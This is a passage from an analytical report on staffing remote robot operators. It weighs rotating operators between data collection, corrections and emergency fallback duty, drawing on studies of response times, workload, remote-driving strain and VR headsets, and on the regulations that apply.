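Another way to divide the work is to keep a teleoperator on call for corrections. *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Shanghai AI Laboratory in which two people supervise twelve robots. A floor operator walks among the robots, puts objects back in place and presses a key on a portable keyboard when a robot needs a takeover. The system then notifies a teleoperator, who stays at her station, and sends that robot's camera view to her virtual-reality headset. She steers the robot out of trouble. Software trained on the floor operator's key presses can also call her.

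The teleoperator's job is very similar to pooled fallback duty, because she turns to a robot that is already in difficulty and that she may not have been following. But the floor operator spends hours watching the robots fail, and so gets most of the practice at recognising why they do. According to Zhai and colleagues, the floor operator learns to tell when the software is about to fail and sets up the scenes that are hardest for it.

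Zhai and colleagues separated the two jobs to reduce task switching and make the most of the teleoperator's training, which often takes weeks or months. She has to learn, for example, to lift a test tube well clear of the rack before inserting it, and to slow down during the insertion. This is an argument against rotating staff, but their experiments don't test it, because the matched comparisons all used the same two-person arrangement and differed in how software selected recordings for training. The argument also concerns a skilled teleoperator who would otherwise be walking around resetting beakers. An operator who alternates between corrections and fallback duty at one desk wastes much less of that training.

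The system gave teleoperators a lot of practice. Across four laboratory tasks, such as putting a beaker in a fridge, each round of training used between 134 and 352 recoveries, for a total of 1,627. The robots' success rates rose from 20–55% to 80–95%. The main text doesn't include takeovers per hour or hours of labour, so readers can't calculate the teleoperator's utilisation. An operator in the example fleet of 200 delivery robots handles about 40 requests a shift, so she would need about 41 shifts to handle 1,627, and she could resolve many of those without using the controls.

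HELP had six robots per person, or twelve per teleoperator. These figures aren't comparable with the 50 robots per operator in the example fleet, because HELP's robots were still learning and needed someone to reset their work.

### Corrections become rarer as the robot learns

*Mulligan* shows how quickly this kind of practice can shrink. Ankile and colleagues at Stanford trained a robot arm to insert a pen into a holder, put a nut on a peg and seat a rope in two clips. An operator watched every attempt and could take over at any time. Together, the operator and the robot completed 98% of 1,009 attempts that the robot started. In the final tests without an operator, the robot completed 76% of the pen insertions, 72% of the nuts and 34% of the ropes.

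The 98% is encouraging about what a ready and attentive operator can rescue. But the lead author designed the method, built the system and did most of the operating, so a hired operator might do less well. A comparison campaign with randomly placed objects also reached 98%, so the figure doesn't show that *Mulligan*'s way of choosing practice cases helps people finish tasks.

In that comparison campaign, the operator had control for 30% of the recorded time in the first round of nut corrections. By the fifth round, this had fallen to 12%, or about 90 seconds across 50 attempts. Ankile and colleagues describe the operator in this kind of collection as "increasingly passive", which is the problem a blended job is supposed to solve. In the rope task, which the robot never learned to do well, the operator's share of control fell only from 44% to 35%.

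*Mulligan* counters this by choosing where attempts begin. The operator places the objects where the robot failed in its last test, then uses the remaining attempts for arrangements the robot has hardly tried. This works because failures can cluster. In one example, 95% of them came from 25% of the starting positions.

After the robot makes a serious mistake, the operator finishes correcting it, puts everything back as it was and records a demonstration of the whole task. If the robot drops a nut, the correction alone shows it how to pick the nut up again but not how to avoid dropping it. With this method, the operator controlled the robot for 54% of the recorded time in the first round of nut training and 17% in the fifth.

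That is still a large drop, but employers can use the idea even where nobody needs the data. A fleet's logs show where its robots got stuck, and an operator who practises on those cases will face more problems in an hour than one who waits for them to occur. Working through the same case twice may also help, first to recover from the error and then to work out what the robot should have done.

In some training, operators eventually stop correcting the robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes a fleet of up to 96 two-armed robots. After training on demonstrations, the robots' average success rate on five tasks was 36%, and human-gated DAgger raised it to 81%. From then on, the robots learned from their own successful attempts, and the software gave extra weight to moments that resembled the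 lead-up to a failure. Average success reached 97%. On the task that used all 96 robots, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the success rate rose from 79% to 98%.

During the 96-robot run, which lasted nearly seven hours without the lunch break, operators marked each attempt as a success or failure, reset the objects and watched for danger. They made no demonstrations or corrections. Rotating into that job would give a fallback operator no practice at the controls and only a little at judging what had gone wrong. (The run also had a fault about every 22 minutes. These were equipment problems, such as a lost connection to a sensor, so the figure says nothing about how often robots need a takeover.)

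Real emergencies and corrections both come from weaknesses in the robot's software, so both become rarer as the software improves. If an operator corrects the same robots that she backs up, on the same tasks, she will lose her practice just as emergencies become rare. She needs to train a less capable robot than the ones in service, such as one that is learning a new task or preparing for a new site. This can continue for years at a company that always has something new to teach its robots, but not at one with a single finished product.

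In the fleet study, six teleoperators each attempted every task 20 times, and the trained robots outperformed them on all five tasks. The teleoperators succeeded in about 75% of their attempts at phone packing. An operator therefore shouldn't take control merely because she expects to do better than the robot. But teleoperating fine movements is evidently difficult even for professionals, so someone who must do it in an emergency probably needs regular practice.

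### What companies do now

Encord plans to run data collection and teleoperation at the same site. Its co-founder Ulrik Hansen told the Los Angeles Times that the company would set up a teleoperation centre within three months at its facility in Hayward, California, where pilots already record data in a replica home. Hundreds of teleoperators would learn where robots' software fails and step in when necessary. It isn't clear whether the pilots who record data would also take turns in the centre. Hansen also said that teleoperation could later move to cheaper places abroad or to the Midwest. If the data work stayed in Hayward, operators could then no longer rotate between the two jobs.

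Tutor Intelligence, a robotics company in Watertown, Massachusetts, has a site with 100 robots for collecting movement data. Ten of its remote operators are in Boston and the rest are in Mexico and the Philippines. Their recordings are helping to train Sonny, a factory robot due for release later in 2026. These operators already cope with distance and network delay, so their work is closer to fallback duty than that of Flores, who can walk over and empty the mug. They would be obvious candidates to back up Sonny in customers' factories, but the Los Angeles Times doesn't report that they will.

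Telexistence's operators in Manila, who take over when its shelf-stocking robots fail, also help to train the robots. They seem to do both jobs at once, presumably because the company records their takeovers. The company therefore doesn't need to organise a rotation, but the operators get no extra practice from data collection, because they would have done each recorded takeover anyway.

Several companies could therefore rotate operators between data work and fallback duty, but none of these accounts describes them doing so. The closest example is 1X's part-time post, in which the operator starts by recording data and later moves to helping customers. That move is a promotion rather than a rotation, and the advert doesn't mention operators returning to data collection to keep in practice.

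Rotation is tempting because training data can sell for a high price. Encord charges clients up to $1,000 an hour for it, although that top price has to cover equipment, premises and checking as well as wages. With the invented costs used earlier, $20 an hour for an operator and $6 for a robot, data work by an extra operator breaks even if each hour of work produces $26 worth of recordings. If only a quarter of her time ends up as usable recording, the data must sell for $104 per recorded hour to break even. A specialist might easily get that price, but a delivery company may find no buyer for recordings of its own robots, which would then be worth only what they save its developers.

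### Quotas, clean recordings and readiness

An operator with a recording quota has a reason to ignore an emergency for a few seconds while she finishes a recording. This hardly matters for a 15-second demonstration, because she can finish it and still answer within a 30-second target, and if she drops it she loses only about seven seconds of work on average. But packing a phone takes two to three minutes, so each interruption wastes more than a minute on average. With five interruptions an hour, she would lose over six minutes of work and probably miss her bonus.

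Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, complains that the industry counts demonstrations and hours because they are easy to count, although neither shows whether a robot can cope with something new. He has an interest in making this criticism because his company sells a rival training method. But it also applies to judging operators by their output, because the number of recordings they make doesn't show whether they can rescue a robot. An employer could set the target per hour of uninterrupted time and credit any recording that an operator abandons for an emergency. Having no individual target while operators are on call would be safer still.

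Rules about clean data can also teach operators habits that don't help in an emergency. Flores says that more than three consecutive mistakes within 15 seconds spoil a recording, and he deletes it. An operator who does this all day learns to start again when things go badly, which she can't do when a robot has dropped a tray of glasses. One remedy is to have her recover from the mistake before resetting the scene, even if the recording won't be kept. This might take 20 seconds, and some developers would want the recording.

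The developers of the 96-robot fleet went further in cleaning their correction data. Their software excluded the first moments after each takeover from training, because people hesitate or move abruptly as they take control. This is sensible for training the robot, but those moments are the most informative part of the recording for assessing the operator. The system still stored successful attempts in full and marked which actions came from a person. An employer with similar records could measure how long each operator takes to make a useful movement and how often the operator's first actions make things worse.

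Rotation also changes whose habits the robot learns. Zhai and colleagues want teleoperators with highly consistent habits, which are easier to achieve with a few specialists than with a rotating team. But when the fleet researchers collected corrections with only one robot, success on the harder tasks sometimes fell below what demonstrations alone had achieved. They suspect the software had learned the quirks of one setting and one operator. One compromise is to let everyone record, so they all get practice, but train the robot only on recordings from operators who meet a standard.

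### Whether data work prepares people for takeovers

These training studies all measured how the robots performed, not whether operators became better at emergencies. *Mulligan* comes closest because it followed people's rescues over five rounds, but their success rate was so high throughout that there was almost no room for improvement. The operator's shrinking share of control doesn't show that operators improved either, because the robot was improving at the same time.

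In research outside robotics, Kessel and Wickens found that steering a system makes people better at monitoring it. This suggests that recording demonstrations could help operators recognise when a robot is behaving oddly, provided they record them on the same type of robot. But if robot operators resemble the airline pilots Casner and colleagues studied, demonstrations mostly exercise the control skill that experienced operators are least likely to lose.

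Demonstrations are therefore probably most useful for newcomers, who still need to learn how the robot moves and how much the camera distorts distance. On-call corrections seem the best preparation for experienced staff, because the operator has to join a robot in trouble, work out what is wrong and act under some time pressure. Even these corrections leave out much of a real emergency. At a training site, the operator knows the task and the room and may have seen the same mistake 50 times, while a delivery robot can get stuck in a street she has never seen, with an angry pedestrian in front of it.

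### A sample rota

The following rota is an untested illustration for the example fleet of 200 delivery robots, which report their own failures and need four operators available at any time. The company also has a few robots in a test yard that are learning to cross kerbs and pass through doorways. Six operators work in three pairs that start 40 minutes apart, and each pair goes through this two-hour cycle four times in eight working hours.

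| Minutes | Duty | Answers emergencies? |
|---|---|---|
| 0–40 | Fallback duty, first in line | Yes |
| 40–80 | Short demonstrations, second in line | Only when the first pair is busy |
| 80–90 | Break | No |
| 90–120 | Corrections in the test yard | No |

With an offered load of 1, both people in the first pair are already busy when about 20% of requests arrive. (Erlang B, which is related to the waiting formula but applies when calls go elsewhere if every line is busy, gives 0.5 ÷ 2.5 = 0.2.) The first pair therefore takes about 16 of the 20 requests an hour, and each person in it is busy 40% of the time, compared with 25% if all four people shared the requests equally. The second pair takes the other four, so each person recording demonstrations is interrupted about twice an hour.

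Operators should record demonstrations while on call because they can abandon one with little loss. Kerb crossings and doorways suit this well, since each takes only seconds and the operator can drive the robot back to the start herself. Pouring coffee is less suitable because someone on site would have to empty the mug between attempts.

The operator makes corrections while off call because she has to keep watching the robot she is training. The robot could probably pause if she left, so a short-staffed team might relax this rule, but she would then learn less from the session. For half of the session, she should watch the robot and decide for herself when to take over. For the other half, a colleague or the software should call her to a robot she hasn't been following. Each robot should start from a place where robots in service have got stuck, and the company should move on to a new task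 once takeovers become rare.

Over a shift, each operator spends two hours on corrections and about two hours and 25 minutes on demonstrations, and handles roughly 27 real requests. The fleet has 33 robots per operator instead of 50. The two additional operators cost $320 a shift at the invented wage, and the training robots cost about $160. This pays for about 26 hours of data work, so the arrangement breaks even if each hour is worth about $18 to the company's developers.

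A team that has to notice silent failures couldn't use this rota unchanged, because the second pair would be watching the test yard. It would have to leave out the demonstrations or count the operators making them as unavailable. It could keep the corrections as they are, and the half in which the operator decides when to step in would be more valuable to her.

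## Switching from routine work to an emergency

The second pair in the sample rota can back up the first only if an operator can leave a demonstration and start helping a stuck robot within 30 seconds. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps of remote driving. The vehicle notifies the operator, who connects to it, assesses the situation, takes over and later hands control back. The vehicle has usually stopped before the first step. Routine work adds two steps, because the operator must make her current robot safe before she turns to the stuck one and return to it afterwards.

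### One switch, step by step

Suppose an operator is moving parcels with a remote arm when a chime sounds. A delivery robot has stopped with its front wheels on a pedestrian crossing and needs somebody to drive it clear.

An operator called to an emergency first has to notice the alert and respond. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024), a Newcastle University study, timed this step with remote drivers who served as the fallback for a self-driving 40-tonne lorry in north-east England. While the lorry drove itself, the drivers either watched it constantly or read from a tablet. After a request to intervene, they took an average of 2.9 seconds to move or speak if they had been watching and 8.2 seconds if they had been reading.

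Reading also delayed the drivers' decisions, such as whether the lorry should go, by 4.2 seconds. Both times were measured from the request, so the whole delay had arisen before the drivers' first movement, and they were apparently no slower to decide after that. If routine remote work has the same effect, an employer will save more time by making alerts obvious and the work easy to stop than by helping operators think faster.

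The comparison rather favours full-time watching, though, because the drivers followed a single lorry and were told not to look away. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) mentions a plan for one remote driver to oversee several lorries, who would then often be looking at the wrong one. The results also may not hold for someone in the third hour of a quiet shift. Routine work might make that person quicker to respond.

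Operators can also miss an alert. In *Exploring Remote Operation of Heavy Vehicles*, Andersson, Rizgary and colleagues (2023) had 15 employees of the lorry maker Scania supervise ten simulated lorries. Each alert made a sound and appeared at the top of the screen for a few seconds, then remained only in lists elsewhere. Several people missed alerts. In a blended job, the alert should appear wherever the operator looks during routine work, including inside a headset, and stay there until she acknowledges it.

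Next, the operator has to make the arm safe. If it is holding a parcel above a conveyor, she must put the parcel down or move it clear. Someone who is only waiting for an emergency skips this step. The Newcastle drivers just had to put down a tablet.

The operator then changes controls. The Scania employees used a mouse and keyboard to advise lorries and a separate desk position with a steering wheel to drive them, and they rolled between the two on an office chair. They treated this switching as a natural part of the work, although Andersson and colleagues had expected it to be effortful or slow. The problems they had to solve were more demanding. These findings describe how switching felt over an hour and a half, but they don't show how long it took. One difficulty with the layout was that the extra camera views stayed at the mouse-and-keyboard position, so participants hardly used them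 while driving.

In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 participants also switched repeatedly between control modes while guiding simulated cars through roadworks. They chose a path the software offered, placed waypoints, or dragged out a route. None mentioned being frustrated by the changes. However, all three methods used the same mouse and screen, so changing from hand controllers to a joystick could easily be harder.

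An operator who switches from routine work to an emergency has to understand a scene she hasn't been following. In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) measured how long people take to decide which way to send a vehicle that has already stopped. She showed 52 licensed drivers 360-degree videos filmed from a parked car, with problems ahead such as traffic cones, a closed gate or a dead end. They pressed a key to send the car forward, left, right or backwards. Decisions took 5.8 seconds on average with an ordinary screen and 4.7 seconds with a virtual-reality headset, and ranged from 2 to 12 seconds depending on the problem and the display.

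Real operators will probably need longer, because Mutzenich's participants knew a new scene was coming, had no other robot to think about and only had to pick a direction. She also describes early field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles in which operators first looked around with the cameras when they met a problem. The automatic panning alone took 18 seconds.

The headset saved just over a second, which an operator would lose if she had to put one on first. If she is already wearing one to record demonstrations, she can keep that time saving, provided the system shows her the failed robot's view in the headset, as HELP does.

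Routine work on the same streets with the same type of robot could shorten this step. Mutzenich's participants became slightly faster as they worked through the videos. They also decided more quickly when a scene depended on the rules of the road, which experienced drivers presumably know well.

Faster decisions aren't always better. In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people to tell a simulated shuttle when to turn left across traffic. When software drew boxes around other road users, people took longer to decide but caused fewer collisions. In fog, they caused more collisions without taking significantly longer.

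Before the operator moves the robot, she should check that the video isn't lagging. Mutzenich also studied remotely driven pallet trucks in a real warehouse, where one driver's main camera view lagged by three to four seconds. He didn't notice that his other cameras showed the truck heading for the racks. An operator who has just been steering another machine may steer more steadily, but she will be used to that machine's delay.

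Once the robot is off the crossing, she goes back to the parcels and has to recall what she was doing. If that takes six seconds, five interruptions an hour add up to only half a minute, plus the time spent changing controls. The larger risk is that she leaves the robot too soon because she wants to finish the parcels. Colley and colleagues note that participants in the Scania simulation were uncertain when a vehicle could take over again. Their own system therefore tells the operator when the vehicle has taken over, and operators in a blended job need the same signal.

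### Switching between several robots

A second robot may need help before the operator has finished with the first. Colley and colleagues studied this situation by giving each participant between one and four simultaneous requests and 120 seconds to resolve them. Participants could handle several requests at once, but they performed worse when they did. In pilot tests, four requests were already very demanding.

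The control method also made a difference, with participants resolving the fewest requests when they dragged out a route. At the default zoom, guiding a car safely through the roadworks took at least ten inputs by dragging, seven by placing waypoints, or three by choosing offered paths. A method that needs few inputs lets an operator send one robot on its way and turn to another while it drives, which she can't do with direct steering.

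### How easily operators can drop each kind of work

Of the three designs, practice on a healthy robot is usually the easiest to interrupt, followed by recording a demonstration. An operator who interrupts a demonstration loses the recording, and the robot may need a moment to stop, but no customer is waiting for the result.

Routine remote tasks are the hardest to rank as a group because some are easier to interrupt than others. An operator reviewing yesterday's unexplained stops can quit immediately, which is easier than handing back a robot. An operator lowering a crate onto a shelf has to finish or back out first. What the robot is holding matters more than the type of design, since an operator giving a demonstration with a full coffee pot also has to put the pot somewhere safe before switching.

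A button that makes the routine robot stop and hold its position would make many of these locked tasks interruptible. This works only if the robot is safe standing still, which it isn't if the arm is holding something heavy above a person or if the motors might overheat while holding the load.

An employer can find out how interruptible a task is by sounding unannounced alerts at different points in it and timing how long operators take to leave, paying most attention to the slow results. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes a simulator study in which 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control of an automated car when nothing was urgent. The researchers recommended designing for that range instead of the average. Similarly, if operators can usually leave a task in five seconds but need 40 one time in ten,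 they shouldn't do that task while they are responsible for robots on crossings.

### How long the failed robot can wait

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input. But the robot on the crossing remains in the way until it has moved, so the following example also counts the time it takes to move.

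The example uses the Newcastle times for responding to an alert and Mutzenich's average time for deciding with an ordinary screen. It uses reading to represent all routine work. The other figures are guesses that an employer should replace with its own measurements. The operator records the demonstration with a headset and hand controllers. All times are in seconds.

| Step | Only waiting | Practising on a healthy robot | Recording a demonstration | Holding a load with an arm |
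|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the alert | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Make the first robot safe | 0 | 2 | 2 | 25 |
| Change controls and connect | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Understand the scene and decide | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Drive the failed robot clear | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 31 | 38 | 46 | 69 |

The 30-second response target used earlier covers only the first three steps. These steps take 5 seconds for the waiting operator, 12 for the one practising on a healthy robot, 20 for the one recording a demonstration and 43 for the one holding a load, so only the last misses the target. In the sample rota, operators record demonstrations with delivery robots, so their controls barely change and they should take closer to 12 seconds than to 20.

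A robot's safety depends on the total response time. Suppose the robot on the crossing has 40 seconds before the traffic gets a green light. In a simple scene, a waiting operator clears it in 31 seconds and a practising operator in 38, but the other two are too late. If the scene is confusing and the decision takes 12 seconds instead of 6, the waiting operator still succeeds, in 37 seconds, but the practising operator needs 44.

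If the robot is blocking a dropped kerb, where it can reasonably stay for 90 seconds, all four operators clear the kerb in time, even if the scene is confusing. The differences between the operators hardly matter on a wide pavement, where the robot might stand for ten minutes without bothering anyone.

These totals hold only if an operator is free to answer. According to the waiting formula, all four operators would be busy for about 2% of requests, and most of the robots making those requests would still be on the crossing when the lights changed. This would happen even if the operators had no routine work. The company should therefore have the robot retreat to the kerb by itself, whatever rota it chooses.

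### Three rotas compared

Suppose the example fleet, with 20 requests an hour and an offered load of 1, has six operators on shift. Their routine work is recording demonstrations with a headset. The company could let requests interrupt everyone, name one first responder while the others record, or put four people on fallback duty and two on demonstrations until the next shift.

| Rota | Average time before an operator starts on the robot | Requests that interrupt routine work | Real requests per person |
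|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone interruptible | 20 seconds | All | About 3 an hour |
| One first responder | 13 seconds | Half | 10 an hour for the responder, 2 for each of the others |
| Separate teams | 6 seconds | None | 5 an hour for four people, none for two |

When everyone is interruptible, all six operators practise on real requests throughout the shift and nobody sits idle. But every robot gets the slow response, and each operator has to break off work about every 18 minutes. The software could improve on the 20-second average by offering each request to whoever is easiest to interrupt, since with six people on shift, one will often be between recordings.

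With one first responder, the average wait is 13 seconds, but the responder is busy half the time, so half the robots get help after about 5 seconds and the rest after about 20. A second responder would reduce the share of requests that go to people doing routine work to about 20%, as in the sample rota. Ranking requests by urgency also helps, because a responder who is approving a route around bin bags can leave that task to help a robot on a crossing. Participants in the Scania simulation wanted alerts ranked this way so they would know when to drop a task.

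The six operators should take turns as first responder. If each takes the role for 80 minutes of an eight-hour shift, each handles about 27 real requests, half of them as first responder. If one person keeps the role all day, that person handles 80 and the others handle 16 each. Giving the role permanently to the most experienced operator would leave the others with less practice for when that person is ill.

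Separate teams for fallback duty and demonstrations respond fastest. All six operators can stay practised if they swap roles often, working two fallback shifts for every demonstration shift. But the four people on fallback duty still spend three-quarters of the shift waiting, so this rota does little to relieve their boredom or keep them attentive. If the teams swap only once a month, the people on demonstrations can go the whole month without a real request.

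Operators also need to catch up after time away. *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) describes a particle accelerator control room, where operators typically return after about 16 hours off. They begin by finding out which machines are down or causing trouble and which alarms colleagues are already dealing with, and the crew chief briefs them on the previous shift. A robot operator returning from a week of demonstrations would need a similar briefing on closed streets, recurring faults and software changes. Ten minutes should be enough, and could keep her from spending the first hour on problems someone else is already fixing.

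Any of these rotas could include a coordinator. Colley and colleagues describe a proposal for remote operation centres in which one person keeps an overview of all incidents while others drive individual vehicles or manage the fleet. The coordinator could release people from routine work when requests arrive close together. But the coordinator would handle few robots directly, so this role should rotate too.

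### When to keep the duties apart

An employer can mix routine work and fallback duty in the same hour if the slowest likely switch takes no longer than a failed robot can safely wait. If only a waiting operator is fast enough, people on fallback duty should do nothing else. A single first responder isn't enough in that case, because half the requests would go to people who are too slow. Operators on separate teams can still swap roles between shifts. Operators who have to notice silent failures need the same separation.

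If an operator who is only waiting for emergencies would still respond too slowly, no staffing arrangement is acceptable, whether or not it combines emergency duty with routine work. Colley and colleagues cite an argument by Cummings and colleagues that it would be unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds. That limits remote takeover to vehicles that are travelling below about 10 mph or have already pulled over. At higher speeds, the vehicle has to make itself safe before a remote operator can help, however many operators are on standby.

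A lone operator on a night shift can do interruptible work, but if she starts locked work, the fleet has no fallback until she finishes. Small companies are particularly likely to make this mistake, because having one person cover both duties looks efficient and nothing goes wrong on most nights.

### What the rules say about other work on duty

According to Schrank and colleagues, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 requires remote assistants for highly automated vehicles in the European Union to be ready at all times to support a vehicle that approaches the limits of its automation. They don't mention a ban on other duties, but it is hard to see how an operator could be ready at all times while a remote arm holds a load she can't put down for 25 seconds. Interruptible work is easier to defend, particularly if the employer has measured how quickly operators leave it.

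Switzerland's requirement seems to leave less room for routine work. According to SAAM, the Swiss Association for Autonomous Mobility, an ordinance in force since 1 March 2025 requires real-time monitoring of vehicles that travel without a driver on board. If an authority takes that to mean that the operator must watch continuously, she can't record demonstrations at the same time, however quickly she could stop. If it accepts software that monitors the vehicle and alerts her, some routine work might be possible. An employer should ask the authority which interpretation applies before designing the rota.

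Permits and company rules can be stricter than general law. For example, May Mobility allows only job-essential tools at workstations. This would exclude unrelated desk work, although the company could presumably classify planned teleoperation as part of the job. Passengers may also object, since earlier research by the Newcastle team found that members of the public preferred dedicated remote drivers and expected them not to multitask.

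Delivery robots and shelf-stocking arms may fall outside rules written for road vehicles, but a city permit or a customer's contract can still set a response time or require a dedicated operator, so the employer should check both. When asking for approval, the employer should describe the actual routine work, because a regulator who agrees to "other operational duties" may not realize that they include wearing a headset to pour coffee through a robot.

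## The workload and strain that hands-on work adds

Routine work makes a quiet shift busier, which helps only up to a point. Monitors in the Coventry simulation micromanaged when they had too few vehicles, but an operator with too much to do has little attention left for anything new. Students in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues missed more conflicts when they were busier than usual.

Workload is what a task demands of a person at a given moment, while fatigue builds up over hours. Steering a robot arm in the morning might raise a bored operator's workload to a healthy level, but if she does it all day, she may be too tired by late afternoon to deal well with a stuck robot.

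### What a workload score leaves out

The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. The original version weights the six ratings to suit each person. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites research in which the weighting made little difference, and a suggestion that a single rating would be enough. It also cites a warning that one combined score can hide the causes of workload.

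That warning matters when an employer chooses equipment. Participants in *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) found a virtual-reality controller physically harder to use than a 3D mouse, especially for rotation, but the mouse frustrated them more. An employer couldn't tell from a combined score whether operators needed less wrist strain or an easier interface. *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of long-distance teleoperation, found that overall workload was low and steady, but mental demand rose by about 15% in the second session. The researchers suggest that people may need breaks if they use the system for longer.

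*Synthetic TLX* (2026) notes that people normally fill in the questionnaire after they finish a task. For a fallback operator, the task may be a whole shift. Suppose one operator has a workload of 40 out of 100 for eight hours, while another has 20 for six hours and 100 for two. Both average 40, but the second is bored for most of the shift and overwhelmed for the rest. Her rating at the end may be higher than 40 if she mainly remembers the two bad hours.

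Combining routine teleoperation with emergency duty can produce this pattern. When the example fleet's four operators also steered robots into lifts, they were busy 67% of the time on average. That workload looked manageable, but 38% of failures happened while all four were busy.

An employer can measure workload better by asking staff for one quick rating every half hour and recording how many requests were open at the time. Zoox already tracks how busy its staff are in real time, according to Nalevanko. If they are too busy, it can bring in more people, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available.

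### What remote driving does to people

Most research on remote driving uses simulators or closed tracks and untrained participants, as *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) points out. In an Oxford study, *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed sixteen working remote drivers from five companies and interviewed four drivers.

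Eleven of the 16 drivers found remote driving more stressful than working as a safety driver inside the car, and none found it less stressful. They enjoyed the two jobs about equally, though. Drivers described a strong sense of community and felt that they influenced the system's design by working closely with its engineers. The UK's Law Commission had warned that remote drivers might feel detached from the road, but the interviewed drivers didn't recognise this feeling, and one said they never had it.

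Continuous remote driving seems to prevent boredom, but it is hard on the body. Drivers said long or stressful sessions could cause headaches, eye strain, back pain, stiff necks and shoulders, and poor circulation in the legs. One felt physically exhausted after six or seven hours, even with breaks. The drivers reported more fatigue than when driving from inside the car, and it eased with experience but remained high.

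These are the impressions of a few people at young companies, and some drivers were reluctant to take part in a study that might make teleoperation look bad. None of them held fallback duty, so the study can't show how people feel when they alternate between driving and waiting. Drivers said it took them anywhere from a few minutes to an hour to feel immersed in the remote scene, so someone who drives for only ten minutes at a time may never feel immersed.

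Delay adds to the effort of hands-on work. Hardin and colleagues cite research in which workload rose sharply once total delay passed 150 milliseconds, and other work suggesting that changes in the delay can matter most. McNamara gives Waymo's median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. Agents who only advise can tolerate this, but a person steering from abroad would wait about half a second to see the car respond.

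Part of the difficulty wears off with practice. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed Vay's remote driving on public streets in Las Vegas. Hans works for Vay. Safety drivers sat in the cars while 25 remote drivers drove their first 800 km. Over 14,292 km, the safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, about once every three and a half hours of driving. Most of the mistakes were mild, and only two carried a significant chance of damaging the car.

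Interventions fell steeply over the first 400 km, then levelled off. At the trainees' average speeds, 400 km takes about 19 hours. An operator who drives for an hour per shift would reach that point in about 19 shifts, or four weeks, but one who drives for ten minutes would need about 115. A blended job with little hands-on time could therefore keep people at the hardest stage for months. It would be better to give newcomers concentrated practice first and reduce it later.

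Remote driving still takes effort after practice. Eleven of 19 drivers who answered a questionnaire found braking challenging, partly because they can't feel the car slow down. A driver with over 3,000 km of experience still stressed that the work requires constant concentration. Hans and Adamy didn't examine time on task, so their data can't show whether mistakes become more common late in a session. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026), a review of remote vehicle operation, also links it to higher cognitive workload and less capacity to intervene in time.

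### Headsets and controllers

Operators who record demonstrations may wear a virtual-reality headset, which can cause nausea, eye strain and disorientation, together known as cybersickness. *Slide to Report* (2026) cites an estimate that up to 80% of users may have symptoms after ten minutes. The estimate does not cover how severe the symptoms are or what happens over a full shift.

In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week*, Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues (2022) had sixteen university employees and researchers do their normal computer work for five eight-hour days in a headset and five at a desk with a similar display. Their average sickness score was 34.3 in the headset and 9.2 at the desk. Task load was 46.5 in the headset and 34.4 at the desk, and ratings of eye strain were 48% higher in the headset. People took about as many breaks in both weeks, but their breaks averaged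 over ten minutes in the headset week and about seven in the desk week.

Eye strain eased over the week in the headset, but the evidence that people got used to the sickness was weaker. Two other people dropped out on their first day in the headset because of migraine, nausea and anxiety. The averages exclude these two and so understate the problem for an employer who expects everyone to wear a headset.

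The headset was a 2020 consumer model, and the researchers deliberately didn't build the best possible setup, so newer equipment may do better. But teleoperation could be worse than office work at a stationary virtual desk, because the robot's camera moves while the operator's body stays still, and that mismatch can make people sick.

Biener and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 27 people did eight hours of office tasks in a headset and at a desk. Nausea and eye strain did not differ significantly between the two. People had more lapses on an attention test in the headset but apparently reacted more slowly at the desk, so it is hard to say which would leave an operator better prepared for an emergency.

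*The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025) tested teleoperation directly and found that controlling a mobile robot through a headset took more mental and physical effort than using screens. Participants also felt they performed worse with the headset. The headset in Mutzenich's experiment saved about a second per decision, which is a poor reason to wear one all day. An employer should use screens unless the task needs a headset.

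Hand controls can also tire people, particularly when a task involves repeated wrist rotation. But teleoperation can be easier on the muscles than doing the same task directly. In *Robotic Tele-Operation for Upper Aerodigestive Tract Microsurgery* (2026), ten people used surgical forceps by hand and through a robot. Skin sensors recorded less activity in the most relevant muscles, and fewer signs of fatigue, when people used the robot. Employers should therefore assess the particular controls and task.

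### Whether rotation gives people a rest

Employers often rotate staff between tasks to reduce boredom and strain. Mlekus and Maier (2021), in *More Hype Than Substance?*, combined 56 studies of job and task rotation. People who rotated were somewhat more satisfied (a correlation of 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and slightly less stressed (0.13). Rotation had no clear relationship with motivation. Most of the studies only compared existing workplaces, so some of the satisfaction may come from other things that employers who rotate staff do well.

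Rotation was associated with fewer muscle and joint complaints than staying in high-intensity work. It was also associated with slightly more complaints than low-intensity work, but that difference was not statistically significant. Each comparison included only three studies.

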